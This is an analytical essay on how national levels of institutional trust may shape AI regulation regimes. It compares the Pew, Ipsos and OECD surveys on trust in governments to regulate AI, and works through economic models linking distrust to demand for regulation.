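# How National Levels of Institutional Trust Shape the Design of AI Oversight

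## Institutional trust and the parts of an AI oversight regime

Institutional trust is the expectation that public bodies such as governments, courts and regulators will act competently and fairly. It is much higher in some countries than in others. Countries also supervise artificial intelligence differently. Some have passed binding laws, some rely on voluntary guidance, and some leave the work to existing regulators. Does the level of trust help explain which system a country chooses?

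Writers on AI policy often suppose that a country's level of institutional trust shapes how it oversees AI. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) compares the European Union, China and the United States, and interprets their differences partly as a matter of trust, with some systems trusting a central authority and others a free market. That interpretation may be right, but the three also differ in wealth, legal tradition and the size of their technology firms, and a comparison of three cases cannot separate those influences from trust.

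People in a high-trust country and a low-trust country might worry equally that software for ranking job applicants will reject qualified candidates because of their age or surname, and that nobody will be able to explain why. In the high-trust country, most people expect the labour inspectorate to do its job. Parliament might pass a short law against unfair automated hiring and let the inspectors work out the details case by case. In the low-trust country, people expect the inspectors to be useless or to side with employers. Parliament there might forbid the software until an outside auditor has cleared it, give trade unions a vote on the audit criteria, or hand the matter to a body whose head ministers cannot dismiss.

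Theory doesn't settle the direction of this relationship, because the reverse is also plausible. People who trust the state may be content to let it license every hiring tool in advance, and those who distrust it may not want inspectors to have that power at all.

### Strangers, institutions and regulators

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2026), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, treats trust as a belief that another person or institution will live up to one's positive expectations. In its surveys, people trust the police and the courts more than national governments. Any description of a country's "trust level" therefore has to specify who or what people trust.

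Social trust is the belief that one can rely on most people, including strangers. It is related to institutional trust, but one can be high while the other is low. Bertsou (2019), in *Rethinking political distrust*, notes that minority groups in established democracies routinely report more political trust but less social trust than the majority (African Americans are an exception). A job applicant from such a group might be wary of local employers but still trust the labour tribunal.

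Regulatory trust is trust in a particular authority to regulate AI well, and it can be higher or lower than a person's trust in the state. The evidence that it can be higher comes from other fields. Maggetti, Papadopoulos and Guaschino (2023), in *Trust and Distrust in Regulatory Governance*, summarise a European project on the regulators of food safety, finance and data protection. Citizens in all six countries of its public survey rated these agencies above the midpoint of the scale. Parliamentarians were the only group that people who deal with the regulators professionally distrusted more than they trusted. Maggetti and colleagues speculate that the agencies benefit from their expertise and their distance from elected politicians. None of the agencies was an AI regulator, and the six countries were Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands and Norway, so it remains unclear how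 regulators fare where the state has a poor reputation.

According to *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026), Danes trust their public institutions highly but are more guarded about AI. The paper also reports that people in both countries remain sceptical of government regulators on AI but have more confidence in hospitals and schools that use it. More generally, trust in an AI system's competence, trust in technology companies, trust in regulators and trust in scientific experts are not interchangeable, according to *Conditional Values* (2026). A researcher who measures institutional trust by confidence in AI regulation therefore assumes part of what needs testing.

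Trustworthiness, unlike trust, is a property of the institution rather than of the person judging it. *In Praise of Skepticism* (Norris, 2022) assesses it by competence, integrity and impartiality, and compares it with the trust people actually give. Cynics underrate institutions that perform well, while credulous people overrate ones that perform badly, and Norris thinks scholars commonly underestimate the second risk. An inspectorate with decades of public goodwill but no staff who can test software would be trusted on AI without deserving it. Jorge, in *Unpacking the Intersection of Political Trust and AI Regulation*, sees a similar gap in national AI strategies that treat public trust as a way to secure adoption and investment, and argues that regulators should aim for trustworthy systems instead.

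### Distrust and scepticism

Low trust covers at least two attitudes. Sceptics withhold judgement until they know more, which many political scientists call mistrust. Distrustful people have made up their minds and expect bad conduct.

*Trust, Mistrust and Distrust*, a 2021 study from the University of Southampton, used three invented characters to illustrate the difference to ten online focus groups in England. Alex, who stands for trust, believes that the government will generally act in Alex's interests. Chris, who stands for mistrust, thinks it may not, but will adjust that view as information comes in. Charlie, who stands for distrust, is sure that it will not, and that it will look after itself or somebody else. The distinction seems to hold among the wider public. *Beyond Trust* tested survey questions in 11 countries and found the three attitudes distinct, although a sizeable minority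 of people had no coherent attitude of any kind.

Bertsou explains why the difference should affect behaviour. Learning that you will lose €1,000 is very different from learning that you will not win €1,000, and distrust is closer to the expected loss because it is an expectation of harm. It pushes people to avoid, bypass or replace an institution. Mistaken distrust is also harder to correct than mistaken trust, which people discover when an agency fails them, because people who wrongly distrust the agency never file the complaint that might have changed their minds.

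Bertsou also separates three grounds for distrust, which often overlap: the institution seems incompetent, it behaves unethically, or its interests conflict with one's own. Each suggests a different change to the hiring law. If the inspectors seem incompetent, a specialist body might do better. If they seem corrupt, fixed rules would leave them less discretion to abuse. If they seem to serve the employers, workers may want representation. These pairings are conjecture, but they give reason to doubt that low trust alone should favour any single design. Publishing an audit might also satisfy a sceptic, while a distrustful person would assume it was rigged.

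Most of the available data blur these distinctions. The OECD's main question uses a scale from 0 to 10, and the OECD groups answers from 0 to 4 as "low or no trust", with 5 as neutral, so Chris and Charlie could both answer 3. Authors also use the word "distrust" differently. Maggetti and colleagues measured it as watchfulness, meaning alertness to harm the regulator might cause, and found that many agencies attract both high trust and high watchfulness. Under Bertsou's definition, that combination is closer to scepticism than to distrust. So the finding by Maggetti and colleagues that some "distrust" is associated with better regulatory performance is not evidence that regulators benefit when citizens expect the worst of them.

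### What to look for in the law

An oversight regime consists of the laws, bodies, procedures and sanctions through which a country supervises the development and use of AI. It is rarely a single statute. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) propose treating it as a set of official documents, as they stood on a stated date, and scoring each provision. They score a provision's detail separately from its legal force. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework is detailed but voluntary, so it earns 2 out of 5 for legal force, while the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act earn 5. Japan's AI Promotion Act is a statute but contains no fines for private firms. Counting "AI laws" would miss these differences. The method covers only what governments have written down and does not measure compliance.

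Any such portfolio requires deciding how early and strictly the state intervenes, who helps make the rules, and who has the authority to apply them.

A precautionary design bans or restricts AI systems, or requires checks on them, before anyone has shown harm. In a legal text, its markers are prohibited uses, tests or licences required before release, a burden of proof on the developer, and duties that begin at a technical threshold. South Korea's Act defines a class of high-performance AI partly by such a threshold, set at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Whether a rule is precautionary depends on when it applies, not on how strict it is. A duty to register hiring software before use is precautionary even though it is mild, whereas a ruinous fine after proven discrimination is not. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* treats precaution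 as a matter of degree.

The same OECD work reviews studies of health, safety and environmental rules and finds no consistent "national styles" of precaution. Countries are cautious about some risks and relaxed about others, and the claim that Europe is more precautionary than the United States does not hold as a general rule. If that pattern extends to AI, a country's general level of trust could at most explain its caution about some uses of AI, or explain it only in combination with other factors.

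Participatory design gives the public or affected groups a formal part in making or applying the rules. A minister who invites comments but may ignore them is only consulting people. Better markers of participation are a legal duty to consult and to answer what people submit, reserved seats on a rule-making or supervisory body, and a power for groups to trigger an investigation. In the hiring case, a union's right to force a review of the software is participation in oversight, whereas a rejected applicant's right to appeal mainly protects that applicant. Researchers can code such features from legal texts. The project that Maggetti and colleagues describe did this for existing regulators, covering transparency, accountability, participation and inclusiveness, and found that stakeholder participation scored lowest.

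Delegated design gives authority to a body outside direct political control. *Reversing delegation?* (Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni, 2022) describes the features that independent agencies, central banks and international courts share: a formal grant of power over some field, no direct election, and decisions that elected politicians can override only under strict conditions, if at all. The rules on appointing and dismissing an AI regulator's head, the source of its budget, and any ministerial power to reverse its rulings show how closely it fits this description. Politicians reverse delegation when they formally cut the body's powers or add new controls. The paper distinguishes this from using existing controls, such as blocking appointments, and from ignoring the body's decisions.

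The law does not usually grant powers to firms and private standards bodies as it does to a ministry, so they need a further test, which is whether the law gives effect to their work. It may do so, for example, by accepting compliance with a private technical standard as proof of compliance with the statute. A company's voluntary promise about its own hiring software, if it has no such legal effect, is self-regulation that the state merely tolerates.

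A single oversight regime can combine these approaches. A hiring law could ban software that claims to read applicants' emotions, require a bias audit before any other tool is used, reserve seats for unions on the committee that writes the audit criteria, and leave enforcement to an independent agency. Such a law would be both precautionary and delegated. A sound comparison therefore scores each dimension separately and allows for the possibility that trust affects one but not the others.

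### From trust to law and back

If trust shapes oversight, it must do so in steps. Trust affects what the public demands, which affects what politicians choose. Their choice leads to an enacted design, which affects whether firms and agencies comply. The results then alter trust. Each step needs its own evidence and has rival explanations.

| Link | Evidence it needs | What else could produce the pattern |
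|---|---|---|
| Trust to public demand | Surveys that measure trust and preferences between designs separately in the same people; experiments that vary which body would regulate | Party loyalty, ideology, fear of AI |
| Public demand to political choice | Signs that politicians knew of the demand and shifted when it shifted | Industry lobbying, imitation of foreign laws |
| Political choice to enacted design | Comparison of successive drafts with the final provisions and their legal force | Legal tradition, coalition bargains, obligations under EU law |
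| Enacted design to compliance | Inspection records, audit results, changes in what developers and employers do | State capacity, fear of lawsuits, pressure from customers |
| Compliance to later trust | Repeated measurements in the same people before and after a rule takes effect, with a comparison group | Elections, the economy, unrelated scandals |

A single questionnaire can be used to study how trust affects demand for oversight, since both are attitudes, but the results are easy to misread. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reviews research in which people with high trust in government, science and the media more readily accept AI in public life, but many people who accept AI also want it regulated. The review also notes that trust interacts with ideology, and Bertsou points out that trust in government shifts from one party's supporters to the other's when the governing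 party changes. A survey taken the month after an election might therefore record partisanship as trust.

Inferring a suspicious public from a strict law is even riskier. Bertsou recalls an old liberal argument that constitutions should build in suspicion of power, through courts, audits and limits on office, so that citizens can safely trust the people in charge. A country may therefore have many checks on its AI regulator because its people are distrustful, or the checks may have made its people trusting.

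Because the results of oversight also affect trust, the relation between the two is hard to work out from data collected at a single point in time. *Trust and regulation*, by Verhoest, Redert and colleagues, describes trust as both a possible cause and a possible consequence of regulation. *Regulation and Trust* (Rangoni, Levi-Faur and Verhoest, 2026) sorts the possible relations into five types: decoupled, substitutive, undermining, complementary and reinforcing. The popular idea that low-trust countries write strict rules assumes a substitutive relation, in which rules take the place of trust. If trust and rules instead reinforce each other, the strictest regimes might appear in the most trusting countries. If they are decoupled, a country's trust level would not help predict its AI law.

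Trust can also relate to AI rules differently among individuals than among countries. Suppose that within every country, the people who distrust the state most are the keenest on strict AI rules. Low-trust countries could still end up with the weakest rules, perhaps because their governments lack the staff to write and enforce them, or because distrustful citizens have given up on politics. The individual-level and country-level associations would then run in opposite directions, and both would be real. Comparisons between countries are also limited by the number of independent cases. The EU's member states differ in trust but share one AI Act, so on the main provisions they count as closer to one case than to twenty-seven.

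## What surveys show about trust in governments to regulate AI

Three large surveys from 2025 provide most of the international evidence on trust in AI regulation. Their overall results are similar, with between two-fifths and just over half of people expecting their own government or country to regulate AI well. But their country rankings often differ widely. Canada is in the top third of one ranking and fifth from the bottom of another. Argentina is second from the bottom in one and well above average in the other. A study that uses national trust to explain AI laws could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which survey it uses.

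### The questions and the answers

The OECD Trust Survey, which measures general trust, asked adults in 33 member countries how much they trust their national government. It was conducted mostly online and between September and November 2025. The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) reports that, on average, 40% had high or moderately high trust (6 or more out of 10), 43% had low or no trust, and 15% chose the midpoint. The averages give each country equal weight, so Luxembourg counts as much as Japan. A majority trusted the government in only eight countries: Australia, Canada, Iceland, Luxembourg, Mexico, Norway, South Korea and Switzerland. The United States did not take part.

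The same survey asked people to imagine that new technologies, "for example artificial intelligence", became available, and to rate how likely the government was to "regulate them appropriately to help businesses and citizens use them responsibly" (OECD, *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust*, 2026). On average, 42% thought it likely. AI is only an example in the question, so some people may have had drones or cryptocurrency in mind. The wording also stresses helping people to use a technology, so someone who wants AI held back might not know how to answer.

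Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025) contains a more direct question. Pew, a US polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries how much they trust their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively", and asked the same about the United States, the European Union and China. Respondents could answer a lot, some, not too much, none at all, or not sure. According to *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), Pew polled 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, by telephone in most wealthy countries and face to face in most poorer ones. Australians and Americans answered through standing panels. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that a median of 55% across the countries surveyed had a lot of trust or some in their own country, and 32%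 had little or none.

The market research company Ipsos (2025) asked 23,216 people under 75 in 30 countries whether they agreed with the statement "I trust the government of ... to regulate AI responsibly", with the name of their country filled in. Almost all of them answered online, between 21 March and 4 April 2025. On average across the countries, 54% agreed, ranging from 81% in Singapore to 31% in the United States. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, reports these figures and highlights the American result as the lowest of any country surveyed. In Pew's poll, however, five countries score below the United States.

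The table compares the three surveys for twelve countries. The column on general trust comes from the OECD survey, the "effectively" column from Pew and the "responsibly" column from Ipsos, which polled Great Britain rather than the whole United Kingdom. A dash means the survey did not cover that country.

| Country | Does a majority trust the national government? | Trust own country to regulate AI effectively | Trust own government to regulate AI responsibly |
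|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | 64% | 40% |
| South Korea | Yes | 55% | 46% |
| Mexico | Yes | 50% | 67% |
| Germany | No | 70% | 49% |
| United Kingdom | No | 57% | 39% |
| Italy | No | 37% | 50% |
| Greece | No | 22% | – |
| Chile | No | – | 67% |
| United States | – | 44% | 31% |
| Argentina | – | 33% | 61% |
| Hungary | – | 56% | 33% |
| India | – | 89% | 65% |

Twenty-one countries appear in both the Pew and the Ipsos polls. A country's two scores differ by 14 percentage points on average, and the correlation between them is only about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 none. Without India and Indonesia, which score high in both polls, the correlation is practically zero.

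### Why the two AI polls disagree

Pew found that 44% of Americans trust government to regulate AI, while Ipsos found 31%. Pew polled Americans from 24 to 30 March 2025, within the two weeks of the Ipsos fieldwork, so a change in opinion between the surveys can't explain the gap. The 13-point difference is also far larger than the margin of 3.5 points either way that Ipsos gives for a sample of 1,000. Undecided people don't explain it either, since they made up 9% of Pew's sample and 11% of Ipsos's.

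The most likely reason the Pew and Ipsos results differ is their wording. Pew asked about trust in the country, while Ipsos asked about trust in its government. Stanford HAI's paraphrase of Pew's question hides this difference by referring to the government. An American who despises the current administration might still have some trust in the courts, the states or Congress. "Some trust" is also an easy answer to give, and 37% of Americans chose it, compared with 8% who had a lot. The questions also used different adverbs. "Effectively" refers to competence and "responsibly" to good conduct, and a person can credit a government with only one of these.

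But answers still differed by party when the question named the country. In a survey taken two months after a Republican president took office, Poushter and colleagues found that 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. Many people evidently took "the United States" to mean the people currently running it. It is therefore uncertain how much the wording matters, and only an experiment that gave each version to a random half of the same sample could settle the question.

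Pew's figure is higher than Ipsos's in 14 of the 21 countries in both surveys, equal in Spain, and lower in Argentina, Mexico, Italy, Brazil, Poland and Indonesia. Wording alone should have made Pew's figure higher in every country, so it doesn't seem to explain all the differences.

Online samples might account for some of these reversals. Ipsos warns that its respondents in Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa and Türkiye are more urban, educated or affluent than the population, and that its Indian sample is urban. Pew interviewed people face to face in all six countries. Well-connected people tend to be keener on AI, and Poushter and colleagues found that in 19 countries, people who are mainly excited about AI trust their country more to regulate it than people who are mainly concerned do (by 35 points in Greece). The Ipsos scores in these six countries should therefore be too high.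 They are higher than Pew's in Mexico, Brazil and Indonesia, by 17, 12 and 2 points, but lower in South Africa, Türkiye and India, by 9, 12 and 24 points.

The biggest reversal is in Argentina, where Ipsos considers its sample representative. Pew's Argentine respondents were much more likely to be unsure (23%, compared with 10% for Ipsos), but excluding undecided respondents from both polls only narrows the difference from 28 points to 24. Nothing in the published methods explains the difference.

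In India, 89% of adults trust their country to regulate AI, but only 46% told Pew Research Center that they had heard or read anything about it. At least 43% of Indian adults therefore expressed trust even though they had heard nothing about AI or could not say whether they had. Most of the 89% had "a lot" of trust. These answers seem to reflect confidence in India more than a judgement of a regulator.

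### Low general trust, high regulatory trust

In the Ipsos poll, 67% of Chilean respondents trusted their government to regulate AI, tying Chile with Mexico for fifth place out of 30 countries. Yet most Chileans do not report high or moderately high trust in their government, and the OECD found that the share with that level of trust fell between 2023 and 2025.

The quality of the samples probably explains little, because Ipsos also ran the OECD's Chilean survey, again online, though with quotas meant to match the whole adult population. The answer format may contribute more. Chileans with lukewarm trust can choose a neutral 5 in the OECD survey, but in the Ipsos poll they can only agree, disagree or say "don't know". Some people also tend to agree with any statement a pollster puts to them. If Chileans did so unusually often, they should score high on every such statement, and mostly they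 don't. In the same Ipsos poll, 50% of them trusted that companies using AI would protect their data and 47% trusted other people not to discriminate, each two points above the international average, while their trust in government to regulate AI was 13 points above it.

The simplest explanation is that Chileans were answering different questions. Someone can disapprove of the government's record on crime or pensions and still expect it to handle a new technical subject reasonably well, especially if it has no record of failure there yet.

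Other countries show a similar mismatch. Eighteen OECD members are in both the Trust Survey and the Ipsos poll. In the five where a majority trusts the government, an average of 51% trust it to regulate AI. In the other thirteen, the average is 50%. Pew's figures give more support to the idea that general trust carries over to AI regulation. The four majority-trust countries it polled average eight points higher than the other ten. But four countries is a small sample, and Greece's very low score accounts for a good part of the difference.

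### Guarded answers

People under authoritarian rule may tell a pollster that they trust the government because they fear the consequences of saying otherwise. Neither poll ranks China, which limits the effect of this bias on the rankings, but it could still affect results from countries with a dominant ruling party or leader, such as Singapore, Türkiye or, in 2025, Hungary.

Fear does not seem to explain why more Hungarians said they trust their government to regulate AI in Pew's telephone poll (56%) than in the Ipsos online poll (33%). Fearful people should sound more trusting to a live interviewer than on a web form, but the difference is just as large in Canada, where people have no reason to be afraid of a pollster. Hungarians also seemed willing to express distrust online, where 59% disagreed that they trust their government to regulate AI, the highest share in any of the 30 countries.

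*Democracy and AI Acceptance*, a working paper by Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), offers indirect evidence. It compares national averages from an online survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 10. People in less democratic countries accept AI more readily, consider it more trustworthy and trust it more. Controlling for age, sex, education, national income and knowledge of AI reduces the association by 60% to 75%. The remaining differences are modest: a country five points higher on the index scores about 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on scales from 1 to 7, and the difference in trust in AI is no longer statistically significant. The analysis also uses eleven explanatory variables, which is a lot for 47 countries, and Kiss and Rosa-García warn of overfitting.

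Kiss and Rosa-García measured trust in AI, not in the people who regulate it, and they did not test whether anyone was hiding an opinion. Fear probably does not explain why citizens of less democratic countries give warmer answers about AI, because telling a pollster that you distrust a chatbot is hardly dissent, though the line blurs where the government promotes AI as a national project. The association also held when Kiss and Rosa-García left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, where fear should matter most. They suggest that people grow used to decisions nobody explains to them, defer to authority, or come to defend the system they live under. Whatever the cause, it could also raise trust in AI regulation, since enthusiasm for AI and trust in its regulation are closely linked in Pew's data.

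An unrepresentative sample is another possibility. Stanford HAI points out that Nigerian respondents to the same 47-country survey were disproportionately urban and highly educated, although the researchers who ran it found that the differences between countries remained after controlling for age and education.

People may therefore have guarded their answers, but these surveys give no good evidence that they did. A list experiment would be a better test. Respondents say only how many statements on a list they agree with, and half of them get a list that includes the sensitive statement. Researchers can then compare the two groups' averages to estimate how many people agree with that statement, without learning any individual's answer.

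### Trusting people and trusting countries

Even with perfect measurement, surveys would be hard to interpret, because a pattern among individuals may not hold among countries. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) describes the organisation's 2025 survey, in which pollsters asked how confident people were that government agencies using AI would achieve six things, including lower costs, fair treatment and the protection of personal data. On average, 35% of people were confident of none of the six. People who trust the government tended to be more optimistic, but countries with many such people did not. A majority trusts the government in Norway and Iceland, yet more than 40% of people there were confident of none of the six, while South Korea and Switzerland, also majority-trust countries, were unusually hopeful. These results concern governments' use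 of AI, not their regulation of it, but individual and national patterns could differ in this way for any attitude.

It is easy to see how with two invented countries of 100 people each.

| | Highland | Lowland |
|---|---|---|
| People who trust the government | 80 | 40 |
| Optimists among them | 36 (45%) | 22 (55%) |
| People who distrust the government | 20 | 60 |
| Optimists among them | 4 (20%) | 18 (30%) |
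| All optimists | 40 | 40 |

In both countries, people who trust the government are 25 percentage points more likely than those who don't to be optimistic about its use of AI. Highland has twice as many people who trust the government as Lowland, but each country has exactly 40 optimists, because Lowlanders are 10 points more likely to be optimistic than Highlanders with the same level of trust. Perhaps Lowlanders are used to long waits at government offices and doubt that software would be any worse, while Highlanders like their officials and think they have something to lose.

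The arithmetic is general. A country's share of optimists equals the share among its distrustful people, plus the 25-point difference multiplied by the proportion who trust:

Highland: 20 + 25 × 0.8 = 40

Lowland: 30 + 25 × 0.4 = 40

A survey of individuals within each country can measure the 25-point difference in optimism between trusting and distrustful people. It can't explain why 20% of distrustful people are optimistic in one country and 30% in the other, and the comparison between countries depends just as much on those starting points. If 35% of distrustful Lowlanders were optimistic and the difference stayed at 25 points, 45% of all Lowlanders would be optimistic, a larger share than in the high-trust country. If only 20% of distrustful Lowlanders were optimistic, the share for all Lowlanders would be 30%, and trust would seem to go with optimism both among individuals and between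 countries.

Comparisons between countries can also overstate how closely two attitudes are linked among individuals. In the same survey, the OECD compared the belief that government uses good evidence with the belief that public services adapt to changing needs. The correlation was 0.77 between national averages but weaker among individuals. Averaging removes much of the variation between people within a country, which can make the correlation stronger.

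Whether a country counts as "low-trust" depends on the survey and the date. Chile would count as low-trust on the OECD's general question but not on the Ipsos one, and Canada would in only one of the Pew and Ipsos surveys. The OECD reports that the share of people in Japan with high or moderately high trust in the government rose by 22 points between 2021 and 2025. In a different series, the EU's Eurobarometer polls, trust in the Greek government fell from above 50% in 2004 to 7% in 2012. Trust can therefore go from low to fairly high during the several years it takes to draft some laws.

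Polls of individuals also cannot show on their own what low-trust countries want. Even if the most distrustful Italians were the most in favor of strict AI rules, Germans overall might still want such rules more than Italians do, just as Lowlanders start from a higher level of optimism.

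## Whether distrust raises the demand for regulation

Two theories make opposite predictions about how distrust affects the demand for regulation. One, from economists who studied business permits and labour law, holds that people who expect others to cheat want the state to stop them, even if they have a low opinion of its officials. The other, from political scientists who studied attitudes to taxes and welfare, holds that people let the state do more only when they expect it to do the job well. The best test on AI so far supports parts of both. Trust in government has little to do with whether people want AI regulated, but it seems to affect whether they want governments or technology firms to write the rules.

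### Why people might want rules from corrupt officials

In *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), the economists Aghion, Algan and colleagues used a three-step model to try to explain why people in countries with bad governments often want more government intervention.

First, families bring up their children to be honest or dishonest ("civic" or "uncivic" in the paper). As adults, the children can do routine work, which harms nobody, or open a business. Some businesses earn more than others. An honest owner's business does no harm, but a dishonest owner's business harms everyone else, for example by polluting or selling dangerous goods, and the harm always exceeds what the business earns.

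Next, people vote on whether to require a permit to open a business. Aghion and colleagues assume the community picks the option that leaves it better off overall.

Finally, officials decide who gets a permit. They are ordinary members of the community, as likely to be honest as anyone else, and they can't tell which owners would do harm. Honest officials turn everyone away because they fear the damage, while dishonest ones sell permits. Only dishonest owners pay, and only if their business will earn more than the bribe.

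Under this system, only dishonest people open businesses, but fewer of them do so than would without permits, because honest officials block some and others can't afford the bribe. If the community has enough dishonest people, this reduction in harm outweighs the loss of all the honest businesses. Aghion and colleagues therefore argue that voters can know officials are corrupt and still want permits, because they consider business worse than government.

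### An illustration with 100 workshops

This example applies the paper's formulas to invented numbers. In a community of 100 people, each person could open a workshop that earns between €0 and €100 a day, or €50 on average. A dishonest owner's workshop does €200 of damage a day, which costs each of the 100 people €2.

Without permits, everyone opens a workshop. If *c* of the 100 people are dishonest, the average person's daily gain in euros is:

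50 − 2*c*

With permits, a dishonest official makes the most money by charging a bribe of €50. Half of the dishonest owners can afford that, so the official expects €25 from each one who applies. A €40 bribe, which 60% could pay, would bring in only €24 on average, as would a €60 bribe, which 40% could pay.

A dishonest owner opens a workshop only after meeting a dishonest official (*c* chances in 100) and only if the workshop earns enough to cover the bribe (one chance in two). The number of workshops is therefore *c* × *c*/100 × 1/2, or *c*²/200. They earn €75 on average and do €200 of damage, so each costs the community €125. The bribes only move money from one member to another, so they cancel out. Shared among 100 people, the average daily result is:

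−125 × *c*²/200 ÷ 100 = −0.00625*c*²

| Dishonest people per 100 | Average result without permits | Average result with permits | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €50 | €0 | No permits |
| 10 | €30 | −€0.60 | No permits |
| 27 | −€4 | −€4.60 | No permits |
| 28 | −€6 | −€4.90 | Permits |
| 50 | −€50 | −€15.60 | Permits |
| 100 | −€150 | −€62.50 | Permits |

Voters switch to permits once 28 of the 100 people are dishonest. The more damage each dishonest owner does, the fewer dishonest people it takes for voters to switch. They would switch at about 13% if each dishonest owner's workshop did €400 of damage, and at about 37% if it did €150.

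Permits help even when everyone, including every official, is dishonest, because having to pay a bribe still keeps half of the harmful workshops from opening. But people would prefer stricter control, since with 50 dishonest people, permits leave the average person €15.60 a day worse off, while a ban on all workshops would reduce that loss to zero. Aghion and colleagues assume that a market economy cannot impose such a ban. They use this difference between the control people have and the control they want to explain why people in low-trust countries ask for more state control even when they already have a lot of it.

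Regulation also changes what parents have reason to teach. Aghion and colleagues assume that, without permits, honest owners earn slightly more than dishonest ones because cooperation can make people more productive. Families therefore raise honest children. With permits, honest people can't open a workshop and won't take bribes, so they gain nothing from either. In the illustration with 50 dishonest people, a dishonest person can expect about €6 a day from a workshop and another €12.50 from bribes. Families then raise dishonest children, which strengthens the case for permits.

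The model therefore has two stable outcomes. A community with fewer dishonest people than the switching point ends up honest and unregulated, and one with more ends up dishonest and heavily regulated. Two similar countries could end up with very different levels of honesty and regulation because they started on different sides of that point.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Without the small bonus, nothing would make honesty spread in the unregulated community, because the damage falls on honest and dishonest people alike. Aghion and colleagues also built a version in which the bonus comes from cooperation between honest people, and it gave similar results. The assumption that officials can't tell good businesses from bad ones matters even more. If a regulator could test hiring software for bias, it could approve the honest vendors and reject the rest, so regulation would reward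 honesty.

### The evidence from business rules and from the end of socialism

Aghion and colleagues compared up to 57 countries. They measured distrust mainly by the share of people who told the World Values Survey, between 1981 and 2003, that you need to be very careful in dealing with people. This answer indicates low social trust rather than low institutional trust. They measured regulation mainly by the number of steps required to open a business legally in 1999.

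Distrust of other people accounts for about a third of the variation between countries in the number of steps, and about a tenth of the variation in how strictly the law protects employees. These estimates, which control for income, education and population, imply that a country where distrust is 30 percentage points more common requires about 50% more steps. Distrust of companies and of civil servants is also associated with more regulation.

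The correlation between distrust and regulation doesn't hold among poor countries. Some of the main exceptions are former socialist countries, which had a lot of distrust and little regulation. Aghion and colleagues reply that these countries had not yet settled into either of the model's stable outcomes. That may be true, but it means some of the clearest counterexamples don't count against the model.

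Aghion and colleagues also compared individuals within the same country, allowing for age, sex, education and income. One survey asked people where they stood on a ten-point scale between wanting people to provide for themselves and wanting the government to take more responsibility. Another, from 2006, asked people in 28 formerly communist countries whether a planned economy may sometimes be better than a market economy.

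| Whom the person distrusts | Extra support for government responsibility (points on a ten-point scale) | Extra support for a planned economy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | 0.16 | 4.0 |
| Companies (foreign companies in the 2006 survey) | 0.20 | 7.8 |
| Civil servants (the government in the 2006 survey) | 0.03 | 3.2 |

People who distrust companies want more from the state, and so do those who distrust other people. The figure of 0.03 for civil servants is too small to distinguish from zero, though Aghion and colleagues' 2009 working paper, which used a different statistical method, reported a small but significant link. Neither version shows the effect that the rival theory predicts, in which distrust of officials makes people want less from the state. However, all the effects on the ten-point scale are small, and the question is closer to one about welfare than to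 one about rules for firms.

Aghion and colleagues used the end of socialism to test whether regulation affects trust. Socialist states had banned nearly all private business. The governments that replaced them allowed it but required permits, which officials often sold. Under the paper's model, this change should increase corruption, make people want more state control and reduce trust.

Corruption and the demand for control rose in the former communist countries. In a 2006 survey, 81% of households there said corruption had increased since 1989. Between 1990 and 2000, the share of people who thought taking a bribe could be justified grew by 7.7 percentage points more in these countries than in the OECD countries. Opposition to competition and private ownership also grew more.

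The evidence on trust is weaker. Distrust of civil servants rose by about 12.5 points more in the transition countries than in the OECD countries, but distrust of other people rose by only 2.5 points more, which could be due to chance. Aghion and colleagues conclude that their findings confirm all of the model's predictions about the transition. That conclusion is too strong for trust in other people, the model's central variable. Their better evidence is that distrust rose more among the young than among the old, as it should if parents had changed what they taught. The difference between people aged 16 to 24 and those over 65 widened by 6 points more than in the OECD countries.

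These countries also went through deep recessions and replaced their political systems, so any change in attitudes is hard to attribute to permits. Because the transition reduced state control, the same figures could also support the view that strict control protects trust.

One objection, in the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulation and Economic Opportunity* (2021), is that Aghion and colleagues' paper never tests whether cause runs in both directions and relies on correlations between countries in a single period. This does not account for the paper's surveys of individuals or its comparison of 1990 with 2000. But the objection is right about the model's most distinctive claim, that distrust and regulation reinforce each other. Aghion and colleagues describe their evidence that distrust leads to regulation as consistent with that claim, not as proof of it.

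### Distrust and market failure

Paolo Pinotti, an economist at the Bank of Italy, developed a similar theory at about the same time but reached a more favourable view of regulation. Earlier research had found that countries that require more steps to open a business also have more water pollution and more unofficial business activity. This seemed to show that the rules were useless or existed to enrich officials and protect established firms.

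*Trust, Regulation and Market Failures* (Pinotti, 2012) argues that countries with more regulation have worse outcomes mainly because people demand more rules where they expect firms to pollute and cheat, often correctly. These countries will have a lot of both regulation and pollution, even if the rules do some good. When Pinotti compares countries with similar levels of trust, those with more regulation no longer have worse outcomes. The result is the same when Pinotti uses population to predict how much regulation a country has. Making rules has fixed costs, which large countries can spread over more people, and population is unrelated to trust in this sample.

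Williamson, Cline and Xiong reach a similar conclusion about market efficiency, attributing inefficiency mainly to a lack of trust rather than to business regulation. Likewise, if countries with strict AI laws turned out to have more harmful AI systems, that would not show that the laws had failed.

Pinotti's 2009 working paper contains evidence against the idea that regulation mainly serves officials. In a survey of 37,222 people in 32 countries, about half wanted the government to have more control over firms, but a far smaller share of politicians and bureaucrats did. If permits existed mainly to generate bribes, the officials who collect those bribes should be the strongest supporters of regulation.

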